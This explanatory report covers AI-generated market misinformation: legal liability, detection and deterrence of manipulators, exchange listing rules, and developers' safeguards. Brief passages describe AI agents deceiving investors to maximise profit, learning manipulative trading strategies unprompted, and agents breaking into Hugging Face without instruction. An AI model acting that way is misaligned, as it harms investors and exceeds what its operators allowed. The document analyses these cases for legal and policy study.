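Chinese regulators have dealt with this question most directly. Ban Keke blamed AI for the false chip-order story and sought a lighter penalty on the grounds of a tiny profit and a family with little money, but the Beijing regulator refused to reduce it, 金融界 reports. Sun Zheyuan, whose AI-written articles drew on online rumours, argued that he was not at fault. The Sichuan regulator rejected this because he had checked nothing. Sun also cited a long-term mental illness, but gave no evidence that it had stopped him from understanding or controlling what he did.

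Both regulators judged the decision to publish, so it made no difference how the text was written. Bai Yaohua, the lawyer 金融界 interviewed, says an AI tool is not a legal person, so its user must bear the consequences. According to Bai, the Guangzhou Internet Court has taken the same view in similar cases.

Outside securities law, organisations have had little success blaming a chatbot. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled on a case in which American officials had let ChatGPT sort grants by whether they involved diversity programmes. Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) treats the ruling as a warning to any organisation that builds generative AI into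 its decisions.

An honest mistake is a defence in an American fraud case, so the user's prompts would be important evidence. A request to invent a factory fire shows intent more plainly than the finished article does, while a request to summarise the day's news supports a claim of honest error.

### An agent told only to make money

Suppose an investor gives an AI agent a brokerage account and a social media account, and tells it to make money. The agent buys shares, posts about them and then sells. Its accurate posts earn $20 on average and its exaggerated ones earn $60. If the agent repeats whatever has earned the most, it will exaggerate more and more, even though the investor never asked it to lie and may never have read its posts. In a simulated market, a trading program has already learned by trial and error to manipulate another trader through social media posts. AI accounts that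 promote crypto tokens also have large audiences.

This creates the scienter problem. The investor didn't intend to deceive anyone, and the agent that deceived people isn't a person a court can punish. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, calls this "the vanishing defendant". In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), he says that such agents conflict with a legal system that depends on "pinpointing who decided what, and why". LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that the CFTC's rules for commodities have the same gap.

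Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, notes that regulators and scholars have feared for several years that manipulation law fits AI trading programs poorly. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI’s Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) cites academic studies in which AI agents discovered manipulative strategies without human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks what could replace scienter if agents did something similar in the markets.

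Regulators don't always have to prove intent, though. In the EU and the UK, they can fine an operator who ought to have known that the posts were false. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in Aaron v. SEC (1980) that the SEC needs to show only negligence under parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. That could apply to an operator who carelessly let an agent talk up shares and then sell them. It fits a short-and-distort scheme less well, because the sale comes before the lie. Most courts also don't let investors sue under Section 17(a). Criminal cases are harder still. *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (Peterson and Nolette, 2025) predicts that the required mental state will cause prosecutors serious trouble when an agent commits a crime.

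Robinhood's terms treat an agent's trades as the customer's own decisions and make the customer assume all the risk, according to LexBlog. Those terms settle who bears a trading loss, but a contract between a broker and a customer can't supply the intent that prosecutors have to prove.

### Four ways to hold the operator responsible

Courts could work within existing law by asking whether the operator was reckless. Recklessness is easy to show when an operator reads complaints about an agent's false posts and leaves it running, but harder when the operator never checks, unless the danger was obvious. Because the test depends on what operators know, it gives them a reason not to monitor their agents. That incentive should weaken as more reports of deceptive agents make the danger harder to overlook.

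A duty to supervise would remove that perverse incentive, because failing to look would itself break the rules. Brokers and investment advisers already have such duties, and the SEC and FINRA have both stated that using generative AI does not change them, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). The SEC's chairman repeated in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026) that firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools they deploy. EU rules go further by requiring firms that trade by algorithm to have controls to prevent anyone from using their systems for market abuse. *Artificial Insider* (2026), an article about insider trading by AI, argues that firms need specific policies because AI systems, unlike employees, don't feel moral pressure or fear punishment.

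These duties fall on regulated firms, but an individual can run an agent from home. Extending the duties to individuals would be awkward because an agent might post 500 times a day, more than any hobbyist could read. If regulators accepted an automated filter or a written policy instead, many operators would buy one and still know little about what their agents were posting.

Strict liability would make the operator pay for the harm regardless of fault. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) recommends it for a subset of AI harms and predicts that the market for insuring agents will grow. Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, would apply it only at one end of a sliding scale, for example to a company that let an autonomous system prepare the documents for a share offering without safeguards or human review. A company that used AI to help draft routine announcements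 under close supervision would be liable only if someone proved scienter.

Choudhuri objects that strict liability for everyone would punish people who could not have foreseen what an agent would do, and so discourage useful agents. The sums could also be ruinous. Mark Jakob made $241,000 from the forged Emulex press release, while investors lost $110 million. An operator whose agent did the same by accident would owe about 450 times what it gained. Few individuals could pay that, so the threat of a larger bill would not make them more careful.

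Finally, the law could attribute the agent's conduct to its operator, much as it attributes an employee's conduct to an employer. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that the law already looks for people and institutions to hold responsible, not machines. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to ask whether whoever deployed an agent authorised its conduct, PYMNTS reports. Nobody authorised the lies in the example, although they served the task the investor had set. A court would also have to decide whether an agent can have intent to attribute to its operator, as a lying employee does. A program that merely tracked average profits would leave no record of intent, but the decision would be easier if a language model had written out a plan to mislead buyers.

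None of these answers works for every agent, but the case for presuming the operator at fault is strongest when the agent can both post about an asset and trade it. An operator can easily avoid this by letting the agent do only one of the two. A rule presuming fault would have to cover people who split posting and trading between two agents, and exempt operators who disclosed the arrangement and checked the posts.

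### The developer

Investors who lose money to an AI-written lie might prefer to sue the company that built the model, since it has more money than the user, but American law makes that difficult.

Part (b) of Rule 10b-5 applies only to whoever makes a false statement. In Janus Capital v. First Derivative Traders (2011), the Supreme Court defined the maker as the person with ultimate authority over the statement, including its content and whether and how to communicate it. The Court compared someone who helps write a statement to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the person who delivers the speech. A model that drafts a press release is in much the same position, so the user makes the statement and the developer does not. The comparison is less helpful when an agent decides for itself what to post, though the operator still controls the account and can close it.

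People can be liable for spreading a false statement that someone else made. Francis Lorenzo, who worked at a brokerage, emailed investors that a company had $10 million in assets, using wording his boss had supplied. He knew the company had recently reported less than $400,000. In Lorenzo v. SEC (2019), the Supreme Court held that he had violated parts (a) and (c) of SEC Rule 10b-5 by knowingly sending out the lie. A developer whose servers produce thousands of texts a second usually doesn't know that any particular one is false, so the ruling applies far more easily to users and promoters than to AI companies.

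A developer could still be liable for aiding and abetting, which means helping someone else break the law. The SEC has to prove that someone committed a violation and that the developer knowingly or recklessly gave them substantial assistance. Investors can't sue for aiding and abetting under Rule 10b-5, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in Central Bank of Denver (1994). Selling the same service to everyone is unlikely to count as aiding and abetting. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their services as anyone else could. That case involved an anti-terrorism law, but the Court's reasoning would help an AI developer.

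The scienter problem gives the developer a second protection, because if an agent deceived investors and no person intended it, there may be no violation for the developer to have aided.

A developer is more likely to be liable if it keeps supplying text to a customer it knows is running a pump-and-dump, or if it sells a product for running such schemes. A lawyer quoted in Sandmark's *AI Agents Can Move Money* thinks a developer would also risk liability if it marketed a system for autonomous trading and the system failed in a foreseeable way. Claims outside securities law may be easier to bring. PYMNTS describes a court ruling that let job applicants pursue discrimination claims against Workday, a software company, on the theory that its screening tool acted as an agent of the employers using it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday was liable.

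Law professor Christina Lee calls AI developers "shadow principals" because they influence an agent even while it works for someone else. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, she argues that existing agency law has no category for them and that courts should adapt the duty of loyalty to cover them. Such a duty would help users whose agents served the developer's interests, but it would do less for a stranger who bought shares because of an agent's post.

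The main argument against making developers liable is that they know less than their users. A request for a press release looks the same whether it comes from the company or from a forger. But a developer may be the only party who can see one customer requesting a hundred investor personas. The developer of an open-weight model can't see either kind of request, because other people run the model.

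### The platform that carried the text

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts an AI-written lie about a company on X, investors generally can't sue X for carrying it. Section 230 doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions, but prosecutors would have to prove that the platform knew about the fraud.

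Section 230 probably doesn't protect a service from liability for text that its own model composes. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, and a service whose chatbot writes a paragraph seems to fit. Defenders of immunity can reply that the user's prompt and other people's writing determine the output, so the model is only a tool. The Supreme Court hasn't settled the question.

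Summaries of users' posts fall between these cases. In April 2024 X's chatbot, Grok, drew on users' posts to write a false trending headline that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with missiles. A false report like that could move oil prices. Even if X lost immunity because Grok wrote the headline, the SEC would still have to show that X's staff knew about the error or recklessly ignored it to hold X liable for fraud.

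Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that hosts users' content can lose its protection from liability if it knows the content is illegal and doesn't act quickly. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of certain crimes, including fraud and the market manipulation offences in sections 89 and 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012. These duties took effect in March 2025, and platforms that breach them face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

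### Tom Lin's proposals

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, wants regulators to work through enforcement because legislation is slow. In Temple 10-Q's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct* (2026), which summarises his *Ohio State Law Journal* article, he recommends tougher penalties and better incentives for brokers, asset managers and other intermediaries. He also wants regulators to add AI scenarios to their examinations and stress tests. For ordinary investors, he recommends long-term passive investing, which makes a false story about one company matter less.

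He models penalties on the culpability score in the federal sentencing guidelines, according to The Regulatory Review. A company starts with 5 points, and an effective compliance programme normally takes off 3. That cuts the recommended fine by 60%, from between one and two times a base amount to between 0.4 and 0.8 times. A similar discount could reward firms that tried to prevent AI misconduct.

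Critics of this approach say firms can't plan around rules they discover only when someone is punished, and that similar violations may bring different penalties. Lin accepts that regulators should also publish clear guidance. More importantly, higher penalties matter only after someone has been found liable, so they don't solve the scienter problem. They also fall on intermediaries, while in most known AI cases individuals produced the content.

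### The Warner-Kennedy bill and other measures

The most direct attempt to solve the scienter problem was the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act*, a 2023 bill by U.S. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy (identified as S. 3554 in Lux and Mistry's *Towards Responsible AI*, 2024). It would have deemed anyone who deployed an AI model, or caused someone to deploy it, to have the required state of mind for whatever the model did. Defendants could avoid liability by showing that they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation, such as enforcing written policies.

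Its wording covered not just autonomous agents but "any outcome resulting from the use of such model", so a developer could have had to defend itself whenever a customer used its chatbot to write a lie. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) calls this bad economics and bad law that would assign blame clumsily. A clause covering only what an agent does without a person's approval would avoid most of that objection.

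The 2023 bill would also have tripled the maximum civil penalty for violations involving "machine-manipulated media". The bill took that term from a law that defines it as video, images and audio, so the increase apparently wouldn't have applied to a forged press release.

That bill expired with the old Congress in January 2025. Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), on August 6, 2026. PolicyRisk's *FAIRR Act* describes a milder bill that would give the SEC 180 days to write rules on testing, monitoring and human oversight for listed companies, brokers and dealers. The bill would also clarify that using AI doesn't let firms avoid securities law. If that summary is complete, the senators have dropped the clause that deemed operators to have intent, and the bill no longer covers individuals who run an agent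 at home.

| Measure | Who would have new duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warner-Kennedy bill, US | Listed companies, brokers and dealers | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee in August |
| AI AGENT Act, US | Online platforms and sellers of agents | Introduced in the Senate |
| SCAM Act, US | Platforms that sell advertising | Introduced in both houses |
| Product Liability Directive, EU | Makers of defective products, including software | Member states must apply it from December 9 |
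| Online Safety Act, UK | Social media and search services | Illegal-content duties in force since March 2025 |

The AI AGENT Act, another Warner bill, is mainly about letting people use agents for shopping and similar tasks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that a draft included a list of software providers whose agents people could trace to a human owner, including on social media. That would make it easier to trace agents used honestly, but manipulators would have little reason to use a traceable one. The SCAM Act would ban platforms from showing fraudulent paid advertisements without having taken reasonable steps to prevent them (Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026)). It could help against the faked videos that lure people into share-tipping groups, but it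 doesn't cover ordinary posts.

The EU directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of fault, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so people who lost money on shares could not use it. The European Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

Some American lawmakers want to loosen the rules instead. In August 2026, 78 groups opposed "AI sandbox" provisions in the CLARITY Act, a Senate crypto bill, saying the provisions would give broad waivers from federal rules (Americans for Financial Reform's *Nearly 80 Civil Rights, Labor, Consumer, Tech Accountability Groups Oppose AI Sandbox* (2026)). Atkins also rejects the idea that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. Foster and Sherman wrote to him in June to ask what liability developers bear for agents that trade on their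 own, and when a developer must register as a broker or adviser. Until Congress or the SEC answers, courts will probably have to decide these questions case by case.

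## How are manipulators caught, and does punishment deter them?

Investigators usually catch manipulators by following the trades. Anyone who profits from a false story must hold a position when the price moves, and brokers normally know their customers' names. AI does little to hide those trades, but it makes attempts cheaper. A fine deters people only if they think they might get caught. For a fine to deter a scheme like Sun Zheyuan's false soda ash articles, the chance of being caught has to be above about 17.5%. The trades are hardest to follow when the manipulator is abroad, uses someone else's account or deals in crypto, and someone who spreads a false story for reasons other than profit may not trade at all.

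### Two trails

Investigators can trace content to its author through the account that posted it, the phone number or email address linked to that account, and the internet connection. A careful manipulator can obscure all of these, and can use a language model to vary the writing style so that investigators can't easily tell that two posts have the same author. Even if they identify the author, they still have to show that the person wasn't just mistaken.

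The trades are harder to disguise because the manipulator has to take a position before the price moves and close it afterwards. Investigators can list the accounts that bought shortly before a story and sold soon after it. Many innocent traders will be on that list by chance, but few will be on the lists for several stories. If an innocent trader has a 4% chance of fitting the pattern for one story, the chance of fitting it for three unrelated stories is 0.04³, or about one in 16,000. Day traders would match more often because they trade on most big price moves. Still, a manipulator who uses AI to run many schemes gives investigators a clearer pattern with each one.

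### From a suspicious trade to a name

Many cases begin with a report from a broker. In the EU and the UK, brokers and exchanges must tell the regulator about orders and trades they suspect are abusive. American brokers file confidential reports with the Treasury about suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more. Investors also complain, as they did about Sun's articles.

American regulators can then search the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders for shares and listed options. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that the database links every step of an order, from the customer's instruction to the trade or cancellation. It also gives each customer a code, so regulators can follow one person's trading across several brokers. The database recorded 154 trillion events in 2024.

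In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove names, addresses and years of birth from the database to protect privacy, so investigators who find suspicious trading under a customer's code must ask the broker who the customer is. They mostly do this through a system called electronic blue sheets, which gives the customer's name, address and taxpayer number but covers only completed trades.

The SEC is reviewing the whole system, partly because of its cost. It expected the audit trail to cost about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million. To save money, the SEC decided in March 2026 to let the exchanges delete data more than three years old, according to RegAlert (2026). That could make slow investigations harder. The 2024 charges against Andrew Left, for example, covered some trades from 2018. Brokers must keep their main trading records for six years, but those don't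 show the whole path of an order.

Trading records show who profited but not who wrote the story or what they knew. Messages, phone records and payments can reveal this, as Left's messages and Christopher Woolcott's phone records did. A manipulator's conversations with a chatbot could do the same.

Accomplices can also expose a scheme. *The SEC's Enforcement Agenda Defined* (2026), by Outten & Golden, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, argues that insiders remain critical to uncovering manipulation. A writer whom promoters had tried to hire exposed the paid articles on Seeking Alpha. AI could weaken this source of evidence, because a promoter who uses a language model doesn't need to hire writers, and fewer people then know about the scheme.

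### How likely must punishment be?

Sun lost his gain of about 85,000 yuan and had to pay a fine of 400,000 yuan. Suppose a manipulator is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters. If p is the chance of getting caught, then

expected profit = (1 − p) × 85,000 − p × 400,000

This is zero when p is 85,000 / 485,000, or about 17.5%. If p is lower, the scheme makes money on average. In general, a fine of k times the gain deters a risk-neutral person when p is above 1 / (1 + k). China's fines range from one to ten times the gain, so p must be above 50% for the smallest fine to deter and above about 9% for the largest.

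The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of getting caught needed to deter |
|---|---|
| Sun's figures | 17.5% |
| The articles cost 20,000 yuan to produce | 13.4% |
| Ten schemes, each investigated separately | 17.5% for each |
| Ten schemes, and finding one exposes all ten | 1.9% for each |
| Ten schemes, but a single fine of 400,000 yuan and no confiscation of more than the gains | 68% overall |
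| Penalty comes 32 months later, and money loses 10% of its value to the offender each year of waiting | 22.6% |
| The same delay, for someone who discounts later money at 30% a year | 35% |

Cheap text makes manipulation harder to deter because the manipulator risks less money on each attempt. If AI cut the cost of the articles from 20,000 yuan to nothing, the chance of detection needed to deter the manipulator would rise from 13.4% to 17.5%.

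Saving the cost of writing matters more for schemes that rarely work. Suppose only one story in ten earns the 85,000 yuan, and the regulator fines failed attempts too. If each story costs 5,000 yuan, a 0.9% chance of getting caught is enough to deter manipulators. If the text is free, the required chance more than doubles, to 2.1%. That is still low, so large numbers of stories that rarely succeed should be fairly easy to deter as long as the law punishes failed attempts.

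Running many schemes can help or hurt the manipulator, depending on whether investigators link them. If investigators treat ten schemes as unrelated, deterring each one takes the same chance of detection as before. If one discovery exposes all ten, and the fine grows with the total gain, a 1.9% chance of detecting each scheme is enough to deter the manipulator. Linking cases therefore deters large operations more effectively than raising the fine for each scheme.

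Delay helps the offender, who can use the money in the meantime. Sun, whose penalty took 32 months, complained that the investigation was too slow, but the regulator replied that it had stayed within the legal time limit, 金融界 reports. Someone in debt may care much more about money today than about a fine in three years, which is why the last figure in the table is so high.

The formula also assumes that people can pay. If Sun had owned only 50,000 yuan besides his gain, a larger fine would have cost him no more than that, and deterring him would have required a 63% chance of getting caught. Prison can deter people who have no money to lose. Woolcott had to pay only legal costs, so most of his punishment was the criminal record, the unpaid work and the threat of prison.

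At the other extreme, Ban Keke's fine for the false chip-order article was so large compared with the gain that even a one-in-1,440 chance of being caught would have made the article a bad bet. China's minimum fine had been in force since 2020, so Ban probably either didn't know about it or didn't expect to be caught.

### How often do manipulators get caught?

Nobody can count undetected schemes directly, but researchers have estimated how common some kinds of market abuse are. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) estimated that traders manipulate about 1% of closing prices by pushing a share's price up or down just before the market closes, and that only a small fraction of cases are prosecuted.

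Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, found a much higher detection rate for fraud by companies, though still only about a third in normal times. They inferred this from the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after which its former clients came under closer scrutiny and more frauds came to light at those companies than at others.

A third is well above Sun's threshold of 17.5%, and a small fraction is probably below it. Neither study is about false stories, so the true rate for information-based manipulation could be on either side of the threshold. A company that fakes its accounts has employees and auditors who may notice, while a person who posts rumours may work alone. But a false story has to be public, unlike a burst of trades near the close.

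We can't tell from case counts whether punishment deters manipulators, because nobody knows how many schemes there were. The SEC brought 15 market manipulation cases in the year to September 2025 and 17 the year before, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results* (2026). That is few for a market with thousands of listed companies, but the count excludes criminal cases and those brought by FINRA.

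The SEC is also bringing fewer cases of all kinds. It filed 303 standalone actions in the 2025 financial year, 30% fewer than in 2024, according to Cooley (2026). The SEC (2026) reports 235 for 2026, about 46% fewer than in 2024. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, says such counts are not the most informative measure, and fewer but more serious cases could deter just as well. But Outten & Golden point to a substantial cut in enforcement staff. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that regulators' budgets strongly affected both manipulation and its detection, so the staff cuts matter unless better software makes up for them.

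### Certainty or severity?

If Sun had faced a 10% chance of getting caught, his expected penalty would have been 48,500 yuan, well below his gain. Doubling the fine to 800,000 yuan would raise the expected penalty to 88,500 yuan, and doubling the chance to 20% would raise it to 97,000 yuan. Either would deter a risk-neutral person. Doubling the chance raises the expected penalty slightly more because an offender who is caught loses the gain as well as paying the fine.

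*Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reviewed decades of research on crime and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more effectively than longer sentences. But most of that research concerns offences such as theft and drink-driving, and people who trade for profit may weigh penalties more carefully.

Studies of insider trading provide closer evidence. *The World Price of Insider Trading* (Bhattacharya and Daouk, 2002) found that 87 of the 103 countries with stock markets had laws against insider trading, but only 38 had ever prosecuted anyone. Investors demanded a lower return on shares after a country's first prosecution but not after it passed a law, which suggests they saw little value in an unenforced ban.

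The severity of punishment also seems to matter. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2024), in *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, examined 530 SEC investigations and found that when expected penalties rose, insiders traded less aggressively and saved their trades for more valuable tips. If manipulators respond the same way, they might run fewer but more profitable schemes. The sample includes only people the SEC investigated, so it can't show how many others decided not to trade at all on inside information.

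For false stories, this evidence favours spending on detection before raising maximum penalties. Left already faces up to 25 years in prison, and raising the maximum to 30 would deter few additional would-be manipulators.

### Where the trail goes cold

Regulators share trading records under international agreements, but they depend on each other's help. Chinese securities law bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, and people there need official approval to send them documents about securities business. Even if investigators identify a suspect, they may be unable to bring that person to court, since some countries, such as China and the United States, have no extradition treaty with each other.

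Manipulators can also trade through accounts in other people's names. Woolcott's use of his wife's and son's accounts was easy to spot, but an organised group can pay dozens of strangers to lend theirs. The audit trail's customer codes link accounts held by one person, but not those of separate people who follow the same instructions. An overseas broker may also combine its clients' trades in a single account, so that the American broker sees only the overseas firm's name. Investigators then look for other links, such as shared devices, money from the same source or orders placed at the same moment.

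Some positions don't appear as share purchases. The investment firm Archegos made huge bets through swaps, contracts with banks that paid out when share prices rose. Outten & Golden describe how it misled the banks about the size of these bets. The audit trail doesn't record swaps, though it would show the shares that banks bought to protect themselves.

Crypto has no equivalent of the audit trail. Transfers between wallets are often public, but the wallets have no names attached, and trades inside an exchange appear only in that exchange's records. Dhawan and Putniņš (2023), in *A New Wolf in Town?*, found at least 355 crypto pump-and-dumps in seven months, which distorted prices by 65% on average. The organisers announced their plans openly, which suggests they had little fear of punishment.

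Investigators have had some success by going undercover. In 2024, American prosecutors charged 18 people and companies with crypto fraud and manipulation after the FBI created its own token and waited for firms to offer to fake trading in it. But when the SEC sued in November 2026 over fake crypto trading platforms that took more than $37 million from investors, the defendants were eight Colorado entities "likely operated by individuals located overseas" (Newsfile's *Eight Entities Used Fake Crypto Asset Trading Platforms* (2026)). That case involved theft rather than price manipulation, but in either kind of case, suing a company does little to deter owners whom nobody has identified.

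When people lie for attention or politics, investigators can trace only the content, and there are no trading profits to confiscate. A large minimum fine can deter someone who wants advertising income, but not a hacker group protected by a government. In 2016 American prosecutors charged two members of the Syrian Electronic Army, which had hijacked the Associated Press's account three years earlier, but both men were believed to be in Syria.

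### Suspending shares when the culprit is unknown

When American regulators can't find the manipulator, they can still stop the shares from trading. In September 2025 the SEC set up a task force on cross-border fraud and began suspending trading in small Asian companies listed in New York. By late April 2026 it had suspended trading in 14 of them, according to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026). In most of its orders, the SEC cited recommendations by "unknown persons" on social media.

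One of the companies, QMMM, had traded between $1 and $4 for a year before its shares spiked to $207 and fell to $71 within a week. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026) says the surge followed social media promotion and an announcement about a crypto strategy.

The SEC can suspend trading in a share for only ten business days at a time, but Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange then imposed their own halts. In late April 2026, none of the 14 shares suspended by then had resumed trading. New suspensions seem to have become rarer since. The SEC counts 13 in the financial year that began in October 2025, which with the first two that September makes 15, so it apparently added only one between late April and the end of September 2026. Manipulators may have been deterred, or there may have been fewer suitable companies left to target.

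A trading halt punishes manipulators only if they still own the shares. In the earlier example with round numbers, a holder risked $200,000 to make $83,000. If a halt left those shares worthless, a 29% chance of one before the sale would wipe out the expected profit, even if nobody ever identified the holder. But a halt after the sale traps only the victims. Cooley notes that some of the suspensions came while prices were still rising and others after they had started to fall.

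The companies may be victims too. All 14 denied any involvement, and shareholders have sued two of them. In June 2026 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to delist suspended companies even when Nasdaq can't tell whether they did anything wrong. Nasdaq can consider whether foreign laws would obstruct an investigation and whether a company's advisers worked on other shares that traded suspiciously. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026) records that a group representing small companies objected that the rule "does not target the wrongdoer; it punishes the victim". Nasdaq replied that the rule is preventive, because a share that outsiders can manipulate may have too little liquidity to be listed.

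### Keeping easy targets off the exchange

Nasdaq has also made it harder for vulnerable companies to list. Since June 14, 2026, companies based in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau have had to raise at least $25 million from American public investors when they first sell shares there (Dunshee (2026)). According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Setting Minimum Listing Threshold for China-Based Issuers*, Nasdaq said that 70% of the suspected manipulation it referred to regulators involved Chinese companies, which made up less than 10% of its listings. That implies Chinese companies were referred at least 21 times as often per company as others, although the gap would look larger if Nasdaq watched them more closely.

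All 14 suspended companies had raised between $5 million and $15 million, so none would have met the rule's new minimum. But the rule might not have applied to eight of them, because their headquarters were outside mainland China and Hong Kong. Five were in Singapore, and the other three were in Indonesia, Malaysia and Japan.

A listing rule also works only if the exchange enforces it. On December 4, 2026, the SEC announced that Nasdaq would pay $8 million for failing to follow one of its own rules when it reviewed very small companies (Newsfile's *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Listing Rule* (2026)). Between January 2024 and December 2025, Nasdaq identified 55 applications with a "high" possibility of volatile trading soon after listing and approved them all (Tommy's *SEC Charges Nasdaq for Failure to Comply With Microcap IPO Listing Rules* (2026)). Fifty-one of those companies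 went on to sell shares.

Another measure, a Nasdaq rule that would delist companies worth less than $5 million, is on hold. SEC staff approved it in July 2026, but a week later opponents gave notice that they would seek a review, which automatically suspended it (Manatt's *SEC Approves Nasdaq’s New $5 Million MVLS Continued Listing Standard* (2026)).

The number of new targets has fallen sharply. Only 13 very small companies listed on the two big American exchanges in 2026 by mid-July, down from nearly 80 by the same point in 2025, and only two of the 13 were from Asia (中财网's *美国严打拉高抛售后 小型海外IPO近乎绝迹* (2026)). They raised less than $300 million, compared with $1.6 billion in all of 2025, according to The Business Times' *IPOs of tiny foreign firms nearly vanish in US after pump-and-dump crackdown* (2026). The $25 million minimum had been in force for only a month, so it can't explain most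 of the decline. The suspensions and Nasdaq's earlier restrictions are more likely causes.

These figures count listings, not pump-and-dumps. Some honest companies have lost a way to raise money, and manipulators could have moved to companies that were already listed, to over-the-counter shares or to crypto. A better test would count sudden rises and collapses across all small shares and crypto tokens before and after September 2025. If the total fell, the crackdown reduced manipulation. If only the count for new listings fell, the manipulators probably went elsewhere.

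## What can AI developers build into their models and services?

AI developers can make it harder to mass-produce false commentary about a company, but they usually can't tell whether a single critical memo is honest, because an analyst and a fraudster might type the same request. Developers learn more from what an account does over several weeks than from any one conversation. Their safeguards do little to stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately.

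### Three people ask for the same memo

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot for a two-page note arguing that a small listed company's shares are overpriced. The first is an analyst who has read the accounts and noticed that customers are taking longer to pay. The second is a fabricator who has invented a claim that the company's largest customer has left. The third is organising a narrative campaign and wants 300 versions of the note to post under 300 names.

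All three may have bet against the company, so a short position doesn't distinguish them. The analyst and the fabricator differ only in whether their claims are true, which a model often can't check. Small companies rarely publish their customer contracts, so a true report that a customer left last week looks as unsupported as a false one.

Refusing every negative note would be a poor solution, because it would hinder honest critics and do nothing about pump-and-dumps.

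A refusal also costs the organiser more than the analyst or the fabricator. If a freelance writer charges $20 a version, the organiser would pay $6,000 to replace the AI's work, and the other two would pay $20 each. Developers therefore have most to gain by being strict about volume and false identities, where AI saves a manipulator the most work.

### Usage policies

A usage policy lists what a developer forbids. It gives the developer grounds to close an account and gives staff a basis for deciding what the other safeguards should detect, but it detects nothing by itself.

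Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans "deceptive or misleading information about a group, entity, or person", which covers the fabricator's missing customer. It also bans fake personas that mislead people about "how widely a view is held", which covers the organiser's 300 names. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, address the same conduct more briefly, banning "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Neither policy names market manipulation, though both forbid illegal activity.

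The policies are least clear about an author who hides a bet against the company she is writing about. Anthropic forbids concealing who sponsored content meant to influence "public opinion, officials, or other decision-makers", and investors might count as decision-makers. But a trader who writes her own note has no sponsor. If everything in the note is true, she probably breaks the policy only if she breaks the law, and whether she does depends on the country.

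Anthropic has stricter rules for personalised advice to buy or sell a particular investment. A qualified person must review the advice, and the client must know that AI helped produce it. These rules probably don't apply to a published note, because it gives every reader the same advice.

The main drawback for honest users is uncertainty. A short seller can't tell from OpenAI's one line whether a harsh note based on incomplete evidence would count as deceit.

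### Trained refusals

Developers train models on examples of requests they should answer and requests they should decline. The model has to judge each new request from the conversation alone. The problem is obvious if the fabricator asks it to invent the loss of a customer, but if she presents the loss as a fact, her request looks like the analyst's. A request for notes by 300 authors is suspicious in one conversation, but much less so if each conversation produces only one note.

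A model can also agree to write the note but work from the documents the user supplies, mark the claims it couldn't verify, and decline to invent interviews or site visits. It can suggest that the author disclose any position in the shares. This adds little work for an honest analyst, who needs sources anyway. Someone fabricating claims can delete the warnings, but the conversation record would show that she had seen them, which would help a regulator prove recklessness.

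### How often refusals fail

*FINSAFETYBENCH* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models refuse 1,881 harmful requests, each in English and Chinese. The requests cover 11 financial crimes, including market manipulation, and three kinds of ethical violation. The researchers based 1,201 of the requests on sources such as court judgments and practice questions for a professional investment exam, and took the rest from earlier test sets.

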